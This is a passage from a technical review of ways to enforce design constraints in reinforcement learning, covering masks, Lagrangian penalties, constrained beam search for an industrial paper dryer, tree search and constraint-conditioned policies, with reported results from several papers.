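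Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, judged that the 2023 method did not satisfy the delay limit well enough. They attribute this to sparse feedback, which makes it hard to tell which assignment caused a delay. Their new method makes many slightly altered copies of the policy network, runs each on whole problems, ranks them by reward and constraint violation, and moves the network's weights towards the better copies. It therefore needs only the final result of each run. They report that the resulting policies fully satisfy the constraints on both training problems and new ones. If so, the violations that remained in 2023 came from the training method, not from an inherent limit of penalties.

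### Spacecraft and uncertain paths

*Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Carer and Abdin, 2026) is the most recent example of this combination, and it adds chance constraints. It trains an agent to inspect a satellite from a second spacecraft, choosing camera positions one at a time to see as much of the satellite's surface as possible.

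The spacecraft must be able to reach each position with a single burst of thrust below a set size, and its total fuel is limited. The program can check both limits using the equations of motion for the planned path, so it masks positions that would break them. The spacecraft must also stay outside a sphere around the satellite. Checking the planned path isn't enough to ensure this, because the spacecraft's position is known only roughly and its thrusters are slightly inaccurate. In one example, a path planned to pass right at the boundary had a 62% chance of entering the sphere.

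Carer and Abdin set a limit on the share of moves that enter the keep-out sphere and enforce it with a Lagrange multiplier under PID control. They tested limits between 1% and 20% and report that the trained policy stayed within them. An engineer could instead mask every planned path that comes too close, with a fixed safety margin added. At about the same coverage of the satellite, Carer and Abdin's method had less than half the violation rate of a fixed margin.

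The engineer could also have used a mask based on risk, like the shields described earlier. But before every decision, the spacecraft's computer would have to simulate each available move many times to estimate its risk. The multiplier moves that work into training. In exchange, the engineer accepts a small rate of violations, which may be hard to justify when a violation could mean a collision.

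### Requirements, budgets and rules of thumb

In these examples, whether a constraint goes into the mask or the reward depends more on what the program can calculate in time than on the constraint's subject. *Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling on NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory* (2026) describes a space telescope scheduler that fits this pattern. A mask removes activities that would exceed heat or power limits, or repeat something that may run only once. Constraints that require an action tend to go into the reward instead, and here the agent earns a reward for scheduling mandatory observations and a heavy penalty if time runs out first.

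The agent can always choose to do nothing for 30 seconds, so the mask never leaves it without an action. But it can also keep waiting until the mandatory observations no longer fit in the time left. A lookahead mask could forbid waits that would cause this, but it would have to solve a scheduling problem at every step.

Some masks encode human rules of thumb rather than requirements. Three of the four masks that Stappert and colleagues use for a paint shop are of this kind, including one that lets the agent retrieve items but not store them in some situations. If a rule of thumb is wrong, a masked agent can never discover this, whereas a reward bonus for following the rule would still let the agent overrule it.

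The clearest exception to the usual division comes from mobile phone networks. Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, trained agents to decide which base stations to switch on and which users each station serves. Each station has an energy budget, and each user may change stations only a limited number of times. These are cumulative limits, the kind that Hu and colleagues handled with a multiplier. But a program can count the energy and the changes exactly, so it can also mask any action that would exceed either limit.

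Jeong and colleagues train the agents with reward penalties for energy use and changes of station. The mask is off during training, so the agents experience violations and learn from them. At inference time, the mask guarantees that no budget is exceeded. With the mask alone, a station allowed to be on for 60 of 100 time slots could stay on for the first 60 and leave its users without service for the last 40, because it would have learned no reason to save energy. Training with the penalty encourages it to spread its energy use over the whole period.

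How well this works depends on how the penalty weights are set. Jeong and colleagues compared Lagrange multipliers, which change between episodes, with weights that rise during an episode as the agents use up their budgets. The rising weights needed far less training and came close to their final performance after a single episode. But they take time to build up, so under tight budgets the agents began to conserve too late. Rescaling the weights removed much of this disadvantage.

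The same arrangement would suit the dryer's limit on SJR modules. A penalty for each SJR module during training would teach the policy where they help most, and a mask would still guarantee that the row never contains more than six.

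## Can search make a trained policy meet new constraints?

When a mask is added after training, the policy can place required modules badly because the mask corrects it one choice at a time. A search program instead keeps several unfinished designs, extends them all and compares the results, so a design that begins with an unlikely module can still be selected. The engineer can change the constraints before every search without changing the policy's weights.

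### Beam search

*Beam search* is one of the simplest such methods. *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026) uses it to improve routes proposed by a trained policy. At each step, the program considers every way of extending each partial route it has stored, then keeps the $W$ most probable ones. The number $W$ is called the width, and the partial solutions are called beams. A beam's score is the logarithm of the product of its action probabilities:

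$$\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

With a width of 1, this is greedy search, which takes the most probable action at every step.

Ordinary beam search often isn't enough when a constraint requires something. Suppose again that the four-slot design needs at least two D modules and that the policy's logits equal the savings. The policy gives higher probability to partial designs with greater savings. Of the nine ways to fill the first two slots, SS ranks first with 6 units and DD ranks last with 2. A beam search that keeps fewer than nine partial designs therefore discards DD and can't reach DDSS, the best valid design.

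### Constrained beam search

For the dryer, Chen and colleagues adapted a language-processing method used when a generated sentence must contain particular words.

1. For each partial row, the policy receives the simulated state of the paper and gives a probability to each of the 44 options.
2. A mask removes the options that would break the SJR limit or the temperature rule.
3. The program collects the most probable extensions. If a row still lacks DEP modules, it also proposes adding one, however improbable the policy finds it.
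4. The simulator calculates the next state for each extended row. The program drops rows that make the simulation fail, for example because the paper boils.
5. The program groups the rows by how many of the required DEP modules they contain. It takes the best row from each group in turn until it has filled the beam.
6. Once the search has produced finished rows that meet the constraints, the program picks the one with the highest actual reward, regardless of its probability.
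7. The program tries every option in the last position of up to four of the best rows, and keeps any valid change that saves more energy.

The grouping in step 5 keeps rows that have made progress on the positive constraint from competing with rows that postpone the DEP modules and temporarily look better.

The table shows how a width of three recovers DDSS in the four-slot example. Each cell gives the best partial design in its group and the units saved so far.

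| Slots filled | No D yet | One D | Two D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S (3) | D (1) | |
| 2 | SS (6) | SD (4) | DD (2) |
| 3 | SSS (9) | SDS (7) | DDS (5) |
| 4 | | | DDSS (8) |

After slot 1, the spare third place goes to P, which doesn't affect the result. After slot 2, the program keeps DD because it is the only design in its group, even though it has saved less than any other. SSS can no longer reach two D modules, and the best completion of SDS is SDSD, with 7 units. The program therefore returns DDSS.

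Earlier versions of constrained beam search need more computation as the number of requirements grows. Anderson and colleagues (2017), working on image captions, kept a separate beam for every combination of requirements already met, or $2^C$ beams for $C$ requirements. Hokamp and Liu (2017) reduced this to $C+1$ beams, one for each number of required words already placed. Post and Vilar (2018) fixed the total number of partial sentences and divided that total among the same $C+1$ groups, so the size of the search no longer depends on $C$.

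Chen and colleagues also use a fixed total. For ten separate requirements and 32 partial designs per beam, the three approaches would store 32,768, 352 and 32 partial designs, respectively. The difference matters for the dryer because the program has to simulate every row it considers. With a fixed total, though, more requirements leave fewer places for each group.

### Results for the dryer

Chen and colleagues tested the search at 11 belt speeds, with widths that doubled from 2 to 256. They compared it with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that needs no trained policy. NSGA-II starts with a population of designs and repeatedly combines and randomly alters them, keeping the better ones. In this test, it used a population of 32 and ran for 100 generations at each speed. The table gives the average energy saved compared with the baseline, in kilojoules per square metre, and the average time per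 belt speed.

| | Temperature rule only | All three constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, beam search | 15.857 | 6.283 |
| Energy saved, NSGA-II | 16.836 | 6.221 |
| Time, beam search | 19.08 min | 8.16 min |
| Time, NSGA-II | 49.17 min | 54.15 min |

With only the temperature constraint, the search saved 0.979 kilojoules less than NSGA-II and took less than half the time. With all three constraints, it saved 0.062 kilojoules more than NSGA-II and was 6.64 times as fast.

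The search also did much better than greedy choice with a mask for the temperature rule. It found usable rows at all 11 speeds instead of six, and at those six it saved 15.0 kilojoules on average, while greedy choice used more than the baseline. Chen and colleagues left greedy choice out of the test with all three constraints because it can't guarantee three DEP modules. They didn't try it with a lookahead mask, so the test doesn't show how much better the search places the modules than greedy choice would with that mask.

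The search put most of the DEP modules towards the end of the row, as a lookahead mask would. But at some slow belt speeds, it also put DEP modules at the start and gave them high temperatures. NSGA-II always put a DEP module in the first position, where the temperature rule doesn't apply, and scattered the others with no obvious pattern.

### How strong is the evidence?

The difference of 0.062 kilojoules is far too small to show that either method finds better rows. With all three constraints, the search did better at seven speeds and NSGA-II at four, and the two differed by as much as 9.7 kilojoules at a single speed. NSGA-II relies on random changes, so another run could easily reverse which method has the better average.

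The speed advantage is more convincing, but the averages overstate it because Chen and colleagues count the search time only up to the width that gave the best result. At one speed, that width was 2, so the reported time is 73 seconds, but an engineer would have to try wider searches to know that 2 was enough. In six of the 22 tests, that width was 256, so the reported time covers all eight widths. In those tests, the search was 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as NSGA-II.

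Part of this advantage comes from reusing simulations. Many rows in a beam search start with the same modules, so the program can save the simulator's state after those modules and continue from there. With beam search, the program had already saved about two thirds to three quarters of the results it needed, compared with 14% with NSGA-II.

The comparison also excludes the 20 days of training. Based on the reported times, search with all three constraints saves about 46 minutes per design, so an engineer would need more than 600 designs before the time saved exceeded the training time. Search makes more sense for a factory that already has a policy and often changes its constraints than for one that needs a single dryer.

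NSGA-II also depended on the search, because Chen and colleagues fixed its number of modules to match the best row the search had found. At the fastest belt speed, this meant eight modules with only the temperature rule and 11 with all three constraints. NSGA-II used slightly more energy than the baseline with eight modules and saved 11.1 kilojoules with 11. This is odd because every row allowed by all three constraints also obeys the temperature rule, but the fixed number of modules probably explains it.

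The energy figure measures the heat that the paper absorbs, not the electricity that the machine draws. It therefore does not reflect the low power consumption of DEP modules, which is the reason for requiring them. The reported savings, 1.9% with the temperature rule alone and 0.7% with all three constraints, may not match the savings on a factory's energy bill.

All these results come from one simulated machine and one trained policy. Chen and colleagues compared the simulator with the real dryer for one configuration, and the predicted final moisture was within 1.5% of the measurement. They haven't tested the rows found by the search on the real machine, which can't yet give each module its own air temperature.

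*RLGBS* (Chen, Asar and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper on a related method, uses beam search without positive constraints to reduce the energy consumption of a conventional paper dryer. It reports consistent savings under operating conditions that were absent from training. The version with positive constraints appears to still be a working paper and to have no independent replication. The closest independent work is *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning for the Floorplanning of Analog ICs with Beam Search* (Della Rovere, Basso and colleagues, 2025), which combines beam search with a trained policy to arrange the parts of analog chips. Engineers can then change the relative importance of different goals without retraining. This supports the general approach, but changing the importance of a goal is easier than guaranteeing a minimum number of modules.

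### Good designs that the search discards

Beam search selects partial designs by their probability under the policy, which learned those probabilities without the constraints. The grouping corrects for this only where a positive constraint is involved.

In the earlier example with a limit of two S modules, suppose each S in slots 3 and 4 saves 4 units instead of 3. The best design is then PPSS, which saves 12 units, but choosing greedily under a mask gives SSPP, which saves 10. A beam search with a width of three finds SPSP and PSSP, which each save 11. It misses PPSS because it keeps only SS, SP and PS after the second slot and discards PP. If the policy's logits equal the savings, a width of eight is enough to keep PPSS until the end. For the dryer, nobody knows in advance how wide the search must be.

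The dryer results show that the search misses better rows. At the fastest belt speed, it found a row that saved 13.4 kilojoules with the temperature rule alone and one that saved 14.7 with all three constraints. The second row also meets the temperature rule, so it was available in the easier problem, but the search missed it there with every width up to 256.

With all three constraints, NSGA-II beat the search at four speeds. At each of these speeds, the search found its best row with a width of eight or less, and wider searches didn't improve on it. NSGA-II found valid rows of the same length that saved between 4.5 and 9.3 kilojoules more. The policy probably gave these rows such low probabilities at some position that the search dropped them even with a width of 256.

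A wider search can do worse than a narrower one, because the extra designs kept at one step compete for places at the next. *Look Ahead* (2026) tested beam search on a robot-control policy that never completed its task when used directly. With a width of 4, the robot succeeded in 18% of attempts and the program took 47 seconds. Doubling the width to 8 lowered the success rate to 10% and raised the time to 87 seconds. Chen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by running several widths and keeping the best result.

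Another remedy is to choose beams partly at random. *VertexCBF* (2026), which searches for control signals that keep a system safe, notes that ordinary beam search can settle early on a single branch that is only locally best. It describes versions that draw the beams at random, giving better ones a higher chance. This keeps more variety, but if the policy gives a good design almost no probability, a draw based on that probability will rarely select it.

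*Simulation-guided Beam Search for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Choo, Kwon and colleagues, 2022) offers a more direct solution. The policy proposes extensions to a partial design, and the program completes each one in simulation before selecting which to keep. The selection therefore depends on what each extension can lead to, as well as on its probability.

This works well in the four-slot example, even with a width of one. Suppose the design needs two D modules, and the program completes each option by following the policy under the lookahead mask. Starting with S leads to SSDD (6 units), P leads to PSDD (5) and D leads to DSSD (7), so the program chooses D. In slot 2, another D leads to DDSS (8), which beats the alternatives. The same procedure finds PPSS in the example with the S limit.

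Chen and colleagues object that simulation-guided search needs rewards during the design process, whereas the dryer's reward comes only at the end. That objection doesn't seem to apply if each simulation runs until the design is finished. The greater obstacle is the amount of computation, because the program has to simulate the rest of the row for every option it considers. Chen and colleagues didn't test this method on the dryer.

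### Tree search

Beam search also can't return to a partial design it has discarded. Tree search records the choices it has explored, so it can go back to an earlier one and try something else. For example, *CASCoDe* (2026), a system for laying out analog circuits, abandons an arrangement after repeated failures and returns to a different one.

Zhao, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints*, combine tree search with a trained policy. One of their tasks is the tangram, a puzzle in which seven flat pieces make a picture, such as a bird. The pieces must form one connected shape and may not overlap. The other task is to fit a set of rectangles into a given region without overlap.

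A mask removes placements where the new piece would overlap one already on the board. It doesn't check whether the remaining pieces will still fit, so the program can still reach a dead end. To look ahead before placing a piece, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of each option from many simulated continuations.

1. It selects a few promising placements, using the policy's logits and, if the user wants variety, some random noise.
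2. It divides a share of its simulations equally among them. Each simulation follows a sequence of further placements, favouring those with good results so far and those the policy considers likely. When it reaches a new position, a second output of the network estimates the eventual reward.
3. It drops the worse half of the placements and simulates the others more often, repeating this until one remains.

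For example, with 200 simulations and eight starting options, each option gets 8 simulations in the first round. The four remaining options then get 16 each, and the last two get 33 each.

The table compares this with other ways of training and using a policy, all of which use the same type of mask. A rectangle problem is easy if the pieces cover less than 30% of the region and hard if they cover at least 70%. The "improved reward" comes from a reward network that the researchers also trained to reject the agent's near misses.

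| Method | Valid tangrams | Easy rectangles solved | Hard rectangles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on examples | 86.4% | 51.5% | 1.5% |
| PPO | 99.3% | 89.5% | 13.0% |
| PPO, improved reward | 99.3% | 94.0% | 30.0% |
| Tree search, improved reward | 99.3% | 96.0% | 51.0% |

Tree search did not raise the share of valid tangrams, because PPO had already reached 99.3%. It helped most with the hard rectangles, where an early mistake can leave no space for the last piece. It still failed on about half of these problems, although all of them have solutions. It was also slow, taking 123.7 seconds per tangram on average, compared with 1.25 seconds for the policy trained on examples.

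These figures don't measure how well search adapts a finished policy to new constraints, because Zhao and colleagues also used tree search during training, teaching the network to imitate the search's choices. Some of the improvement from 30% to 51% may therefore come from better training. To isolate the effect of search, they would have to train a policy without a constraint, add the constraint, and compare the same policy with and without search.

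Changing a constraint can also make the network's reward estimates wrong. In the four-slot example, a network trained without constraints predicts 6 more units from the last two slots, whichever modules fill the first two. It therefore estimates a total of 12 units for SS and 8 for DD. If two D modules are now required, SS can lead only to SSDD, which yields 6 units, but the search accounts for this only if its simulations continue to the last slot. Completing every simulation under the new mask avoids the error but takes more simulator time.

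### What a search needs

Both kinds of search need a simulator that can start from any partial design. Where no such simulator is available, Chen and colleagues suggest training a network to imitate one. However, when Casey and colleagues replaced their constraint solver with a network, the policy learned to exploit the network's errors. A search that examines thousands of designs could find such errors too. An engineer can limit the damage by checking the finished design with the real simulator or solver.

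Beam search as Chen and colleagues use it also assumes that the same choices always lead to the same result. If chance affects the outcome, one simulation per row isn't enough to tell whether the paper will dry. Chance doesn't affect whether a row meets limits on module counts, because the engineer decides which modules go into the row.

Search time is rarely a problem when the result is a machine that will run for months. For urgent decisions, Chen and colleagues recommend choosing greedily or looking ahead only one step. They also suggest using the search to produce many good designs and training a new policy to imitate them. That policy would be fast, but its weights would again be fixed, so a later change in the constraints would require another search or more training.

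## Can an agent be trained to take constraints as input?

Engineers can train one policy on many different constraints and give it the current one as part of its input. The policy can then plan for that constraint from its first choice, and engineers can change the constraint without changing the weights. If a policy does not receive the current constraints as input, a search can work around them, but it has to do so again for every design.

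A policy that takes constraints as input is called constraint-conditioned. If $c$ describes the constraint, the policy is $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, c)$ instead of $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. Training works as usual, except that the program draws a new $c$ for each episode and rewards or penalizes the agent according to it.

### What the policy has to receive

Suppose an engineer wants a single policy for every limit on S modules and every minimum number of D modules in the four-slot problem. Each number ranges from 0 to 4, so there are 25 combinations. The program draws one combination at random for each training episode, and the agent loses 4 units for every S over the limit and every missing D. This penalty is large enough because correcting a violation never reduces savings by more than 3 units.

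The policy needs the limits, the counts so far and the current slot as input. The simplest way to combine the limits and counts is to subtract the counts from the limits, which gives the number of S modules still allowed and the number of D modules still missing. One rule then produces the best design in all 25 cases: place a D while any are missing, then an S while any are allowed, and otherwise a P.

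| Requirement | S allowed, at the start | D missing, at the start | Design | Units saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | SSSS | 12 |
| At most two S | 2 | 0 | SSPP | 10 |
| At least two D | 4 | 2 | DDSS | 8 |
| At most one S and at least two D | 1 | 2 | DDSP | 7 |

When at least two D modules were required, the lookahead mask led an unconstrained policy to build SSDD, worth 6 units. The conditioned policy receives the requirement before it fills slot 1, so it can learn to build DDSS instead.

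A policy that received the limit but not the count could learn to put S modules in the first two slots when the limit is two. But if a random choice during training put a P module in slot 1, the policy would stop placing S modules after slot 2 and use only one of the two allowed.

Subtracting the count also helps with limits that were absent from training. An agent trained only with limits of 0, 2 and 4 still encounters an allowance of 3 in slot 2, after using one of its four allowed S modules, so that allowance is new to it only in slot 1.

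### Numerical limits

In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to keep their expected total cost under a limit that the user can change. In some tasks, the robot earns reward for running fast and incurs a cost for crossing a boundary or exceeding a set speed. In others, it earns reward for running in a large circle and incurs a cost for leaving a smaller safe region. Their method, CCPO, has four steps.

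1. The agent collects experience under only three limits: 20, 40 and 60.
2. Networks learn to predict future reward and future cost. Each prediction has the form $Q(s,a \mid \epsilon) = \psi(s,a)^\top z(\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the limit. The part $\psi$ depends only on the state and action, and $z$ depends only on the limit, so a prediction for a limit of 30 can reuse everything the networks have learned about states and actions.
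3. For many limits, including some under which the agent has never acted, the program calculates better action probabilities, proportional to
$$\pi(a \mid s,\epsilon)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a \mid \epsilon) - \lambda\,Q_c(s,a \mid \epsilon)}{\eta}\right).$$
Here $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the predicted reward and cost. The program finds $\lambda$ and $\eta$ for each limit by solving a small optimization problem.
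4. The policy network learns to imitate these probabilities.

The $\lambda$ in step 3 is a penalty weight, as in Lagrangian methods, but every limit gets its own.

Yao and colleagues tested the policies with 13 limits from 10 to 70, ten of which were new. For comparison, they added the limit to the input of two ordinary Lagrangian methods, SAC and DDPG. They also trained separate policies for the other three limits, using PPO or TRPO, and blended the two policies whose limits were closest to each new one. The table gives the average cost in excess of the limit for the ten new limits, which average 40.

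| Task | CCPO | Limit as input, SAC | Limit as input, DDPG | Blended, PPO | Blended, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 0.83 | 6.29 | 3.53 | 3.40 | 5.59 |
| Car, circle | 1.49 | 12.74 | 14.63 | 11.07 | 9.14 |
| Drone, circle | 0.47 | 14.97 | 19.44 | 0.21 | 7.23 |
| Drone, run | 0.33 | 9.96 | 12.72 | 11.18 | 60.39 |
| Ant, run | 3.25 | 7.76 | 22.90 | 6.73 | 0.03 |

Adding the limit to the input therefore isn't enough when training covers only three limits. CCPO did much better, although a blended policy had smaller violations on two tasks. The blended policy earned little more than half of CCPO's reward on the drone's circle task, but only 8% less than CCPO on the ant task, where it was arguably the better choice.

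Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on the excess cost for new limits within a range over which the training limits are evenly spaced. The bound shrinks as the number of training limits grows. It assumes that the predictions split into $\psi$ and $z$, and that $z$ is close to a polynomial function of the limit. Even then, the bound allows some excess, and it applies to the expected cost rather than to each episode. The policy receives the limit but not the cost so far, so it can't switch to lower-cost actions when an episode starts with high costs.

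*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a policy that learns from recorded episodes and takes a target cost as input. The paper reports that the agent remained safe even with targets above the highest cost in the recordings. A simpler network, trained to imitate the recordings with the target as an input, incurred much higher costs on one task and lost a lot of reward on others. However, the agent can meet a target above every recorded cost by behaving as it did under the highest target it saw in training, so a target below every recorded cost would be a harder test.

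### Logical formulas

A number can change how strict a rule is, but it can't replace the rule with a different one. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) instead lets the user write a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes what must happen over time using operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". In the four-slot problem, "not S until D" would require a D and forbid any S before it. "Eventually D, and after that eventually D again" would require at least two D modules.

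Nobody can train an agent on every formula, so Jackermeier and Abate break formulas down into simpler instructions of the same type.

1. During training, the agent receives random sequences of instructions. Each instruction names something to reach and, in many cases, something to avoid on the way. The agent earns 1 for completing the sequence and loses 1 if it touches something it should avoid.
2. After training, the user writes a formula, and a program translates it into an automaton. Like a reward machine, the automaton has states that record the progress made so far.
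3. The program lists the paths through the automaton that satisfy the formula and converts each into a sequence of instructions.
4. A second network estimates how well the agent would do with each sequence from its current position. The agent follows the best one until the automaton changes state, and the program then chooses again.

Jackermeier and Abate tested 16 complex formulas in three simulated environments. In the first, the agent moves around a grid of 49 squares, 24 of which contain letters, and the formulas specify which letters to visit or avoid. The other two environments have colored regions, which overlap in the third. The table shows success rates averaged over the formulas in each environment. LTL2Action gives the network an encoding of the whole formula, while GCRL-LTL plans a route through the automaton and learns to reach one target at a time.

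| Environment | Formulas | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL | LTL2Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 5 | 99% | 94% | 62% |
| Separate regions | 6 | 93% | 87% | 62% |
| Overlapping regions | 5 | 97% | 58% | 59% |

DeepLTL's success rates for individual formulas ranged from 86% to 100%. It also handled much longer tasks than it had trained on. In the letter environment, training sequences had at most three steps, but the agent completed 98% of tasks that required reaching 12 letters in order and 95% of tasks with six steps that each included a letter to avoid. With a formula whose automaton had 656 states, it succeeded 98% of the time.

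DeepLTL did worse on a formula that looks simple, succeeding in 82% of attempts when it had to avoid five letters on its way to a sixth and then reach a seventh. Training had never included more than three letters to avoid at once, which may partly explain this. In another test, the agent could go to a green or a yellow region first, but the green one was hard to reach without touching a forbidden blue region. DeepLTL succeeded 79.6% of the time, compared with 9.2% for GCRL-LTL, which plans its route without considering what it must avoid.

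Some of these failures may come from the training objective. Jackermeier and Abate discount rewards so that the agent finishes quickly, accepting that this may slightly reduce the probability of satisfying the formula. An engineer with a strict design constraint would prefer a slower agent that is more likely to satisfy it. They describe a version that puts satisfaction first but leave testing it to future work.

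The formula is the agent's entire goal, so an engineer would also have to find a way to include the dryer's energy saving. The automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, which makes the method unusable for some specifications. Counting up to 12 modules would not cause this problem, since the automaton needs only about a dozen states.

### Labels

*Conditional Policy Generator for Dynamic Constraint Satisfaction and Optimization* (Lee and Oliehoek, 2025) divides constraints into permanent ones and ones that may change. One motivating example is configuring a car, where the available features depend on local regulations and current stock. The permanent constraints go into the reward. Each changing constraint has a label, which the network takes as input along with random noise, so the same label can lead to many different solutions.

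Lee and Oliehoek's test problem has three variables, each with 100 possible values between −5 and 5. The permanent constraint is that a certain function of the three must be below 1.2. The solutions form eight clusters of 248 points each, one for each combination of positive and negative signs. The changing constraint is a label that specifies which combination to use. Besides the usual reward, training includes a term that raises the probability of solutions matching the label. Lee and Oliehoek generated 1,000 solutions for each label they evaluated and report that these matched the required signs well.

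This shows that the idea can work, but the problem suits the method unusually well. The method assumes that no solution belongs to two labels, whereas limits on module counts overlap, because every row with at most six SJR modules also has at most eight. The method also chooses each variable independently once the label is known, so it can't produce a varied set of rows that all contain exactly three DEP modules, because each position would have to depend on the others. Lee and Oliehoek list this as a limitation and suggest a more complex network. A label also has no meaning outside the set used in training, so a ninth constraint would require more training.

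### Allowed actions written into a prompt

With a language model, the constraint can be part of the prompt. In verbalized action masking, the method that *VAM* tests on chess, the prompt contains the position, all legal moves and a shorter list of allowed moves. The model reasons in text and then names one move. If $M$ is the list, the reward is

$$\tilde r(s, M, a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } a \text{ is in } M \\ -\text{penalty} & \text{if it is not.} \end{cases}$$

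A chess engine supplies $r$, which lies between 0 and 1. Any positive penalty therefore makes every move outside the list worse than every move on it, and a policy that only maximized reward would always obey. But training also discourages the model from moving too far from the original model $\pi_0$, which may give forbidden moves some probability. With a term of this kind, the best policy gives each move a probability proportional to

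$$\pi_0(a)\, e^{\tilde r(s,M,a)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the term. For a forbidden move, the second factor is $e^{-\text{penalty}/\beta}$. It is positive for any finite penalty and approaches zero as the penalty grows without bound, which gives the same result as a hard mask. At the paper's $\beta$ of 0.001, a penalty of 1 already reduces the factor to $e^{-1000}$. In practice, then, disobedience would come from imperfect training rather than from too small a penalty.

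*VAM* uses lists of allowed moves to make the model try more moves. For each position, the model gives eight answers. If none is the move the chess engine ranks highest, the program removes the moves already tried from the list and prompts the model again, for up to four rounds. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way solved more chess puzzles than a 7-billion-parameter model trained without the shrinking lists. These results measure move quality, not how reliably the model keeps to a list. In full games, the program still checks every move and gives the model up to three attempts to produce a legal one.

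A list of allowed actions would not give the model enough information about a design's requirements. In the four-slot problem, a lookahead mask allows all three module types in slot 1 whether or not the design must include at least two D modules. A model that received only this list would have no indication that it should place a D early, so the prompt would have to include the requirement itself.

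### Floor plans from a written specification

*Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Lara, Milios and colleagues, 2026) does state the requirements themselves in the input to its language model. The input is structured text that gives the total area, the size of each room and which rooms should have a door between them. The model then writes the whole floor plan, listing the corners of every room in meters. It uses no mask, whereas *RulePlanner* recalculates one for every chip.

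The model, a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, first learned from real apartment plans. Then, during reinforcement learning, it wrote four plans for each specification. A plan with overlapping rooms or unreadable text received no reward. Any other plan received the average of two scores, one for having the right connections and one for having the right total area.

To test the model on unfamiliar specifications, Lara and colleagues trained it without any plans that had a certain number of rooms, then asked it for plans with that number. For the results in the table, the program generated ten plans per specification and kept the one with the least overlap, breaking ties by fewest connection errors. A connection error is one change needed to turn the plan's network of connections into the requested one.

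| Rooms | Average error in room area | Plans with any overlap | Connection errors per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 3% | 0.01 |
| 6 | 12% | 5% | 0.02 |
| 7 | 12% | 9% | 0.10 |
| 8 | 10% | 13% | 0.15 |

The connections are nearly always right. With eight rooms, at least 85% of the plans must match the request exactly, since every plan that doesn't has at least one error. The overlaps are usually tiny compared with the total area, so an architect could probably fix many of them by hand.

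Room sizes are less accurate, perhaps partly because the reward includes the total area but not the area of each room. At every plan size, reinforcement learning reduced overlaps and connection errors but slightly increased the error in room area, for example from 8% to 10% with eight rooms. Giving the model a constraint as input does not ensure that training rewards it for obeying.

Much of the compliance also comes from choosing among several plans. A single attempt at an eight-room plan has overlapping rooms 26% of the time and averages 1.89 connection errors. Lara and colleagues report 94% fewer connection errors than HouseDiffusion, an earlier system that averages 2.5, but with a single attempt the reduction is only 24%. Each additional attempt also helps less. If failures were independent, all ten attempts would contain overlaps for about one in 700,000 specifications. In fact, all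 ten did for 13% of specifications, and all 100 did for 10%, so some specifications are evidently much harder for the model than others.

The researchers also rewrote the specifications as ordinary sentences, although the model had trained only on structured text. Overlaps and room sizes hardly changed, but connection errors in eight-room plans rose from 0.15 to 0.37 per plan. So the model can follow a familiar constraint in new wording, though less reliably.

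### Unfamiliar constraints and the cost of training

The form of the input determines which constraints an engineer can state later. If a dryer policy takes only an SJR limit and a DEP minimum as input, an engineer cannot tell it that two DEP modules may not be adjacent. A policy that accepts formulas could receive this rule, but it could receive a limit on total electricity use only if the formulas can refer to electricity. An engineer can state any rule in a prompt, but the model is not guaranteed to follow a type of rule that was absent from its training. Lara and colleagues warn that their model's good scores do not show that a plan meets building codes, because neither the reward nor the tests cover escape routes, accessibility or structural safety.

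A trained agent may fail to satisfy even familiar kinds of constraint. The agent that Jackermeier and Abate trained was tested on 16 formulas, and it failed about 14% of the time on the one where it did worst.

If a program can check a design constraint, an engineer can add a mask to a conditioned policy. The mask guarantees the required number of DEP modules, and the policy, which receives the same requirement as input, can learn where to put them. If the policy has learned well, the mask rarely changes its choices, so it causes little of the distortion that a mask causes when the policy doesn't receive the constraint as input.

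Training takes more computation because the agent has to learn what to do under many constraints. For the dryer, ten million training steps would provide only about 4,900 full rows for each of the 169 combinations of SJR limit and DEP minimum. The network can apply much of what it learns to similar combinations, so it would not need 169 times as much training, but nobody has measured how much more it would need. CCPO also requires more computation per update than ordinary Lagrangian methods because it has to solve the optimization problems in step 3.

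Constrained beam search takes about eight minutes per design with all three constraints. If conditioning doubled the dryer's training time from 20 days to 40, an engineer would have to produce about 3,500 designs to make up for the extra training time, even if the conditioned policy produced each design instantly.
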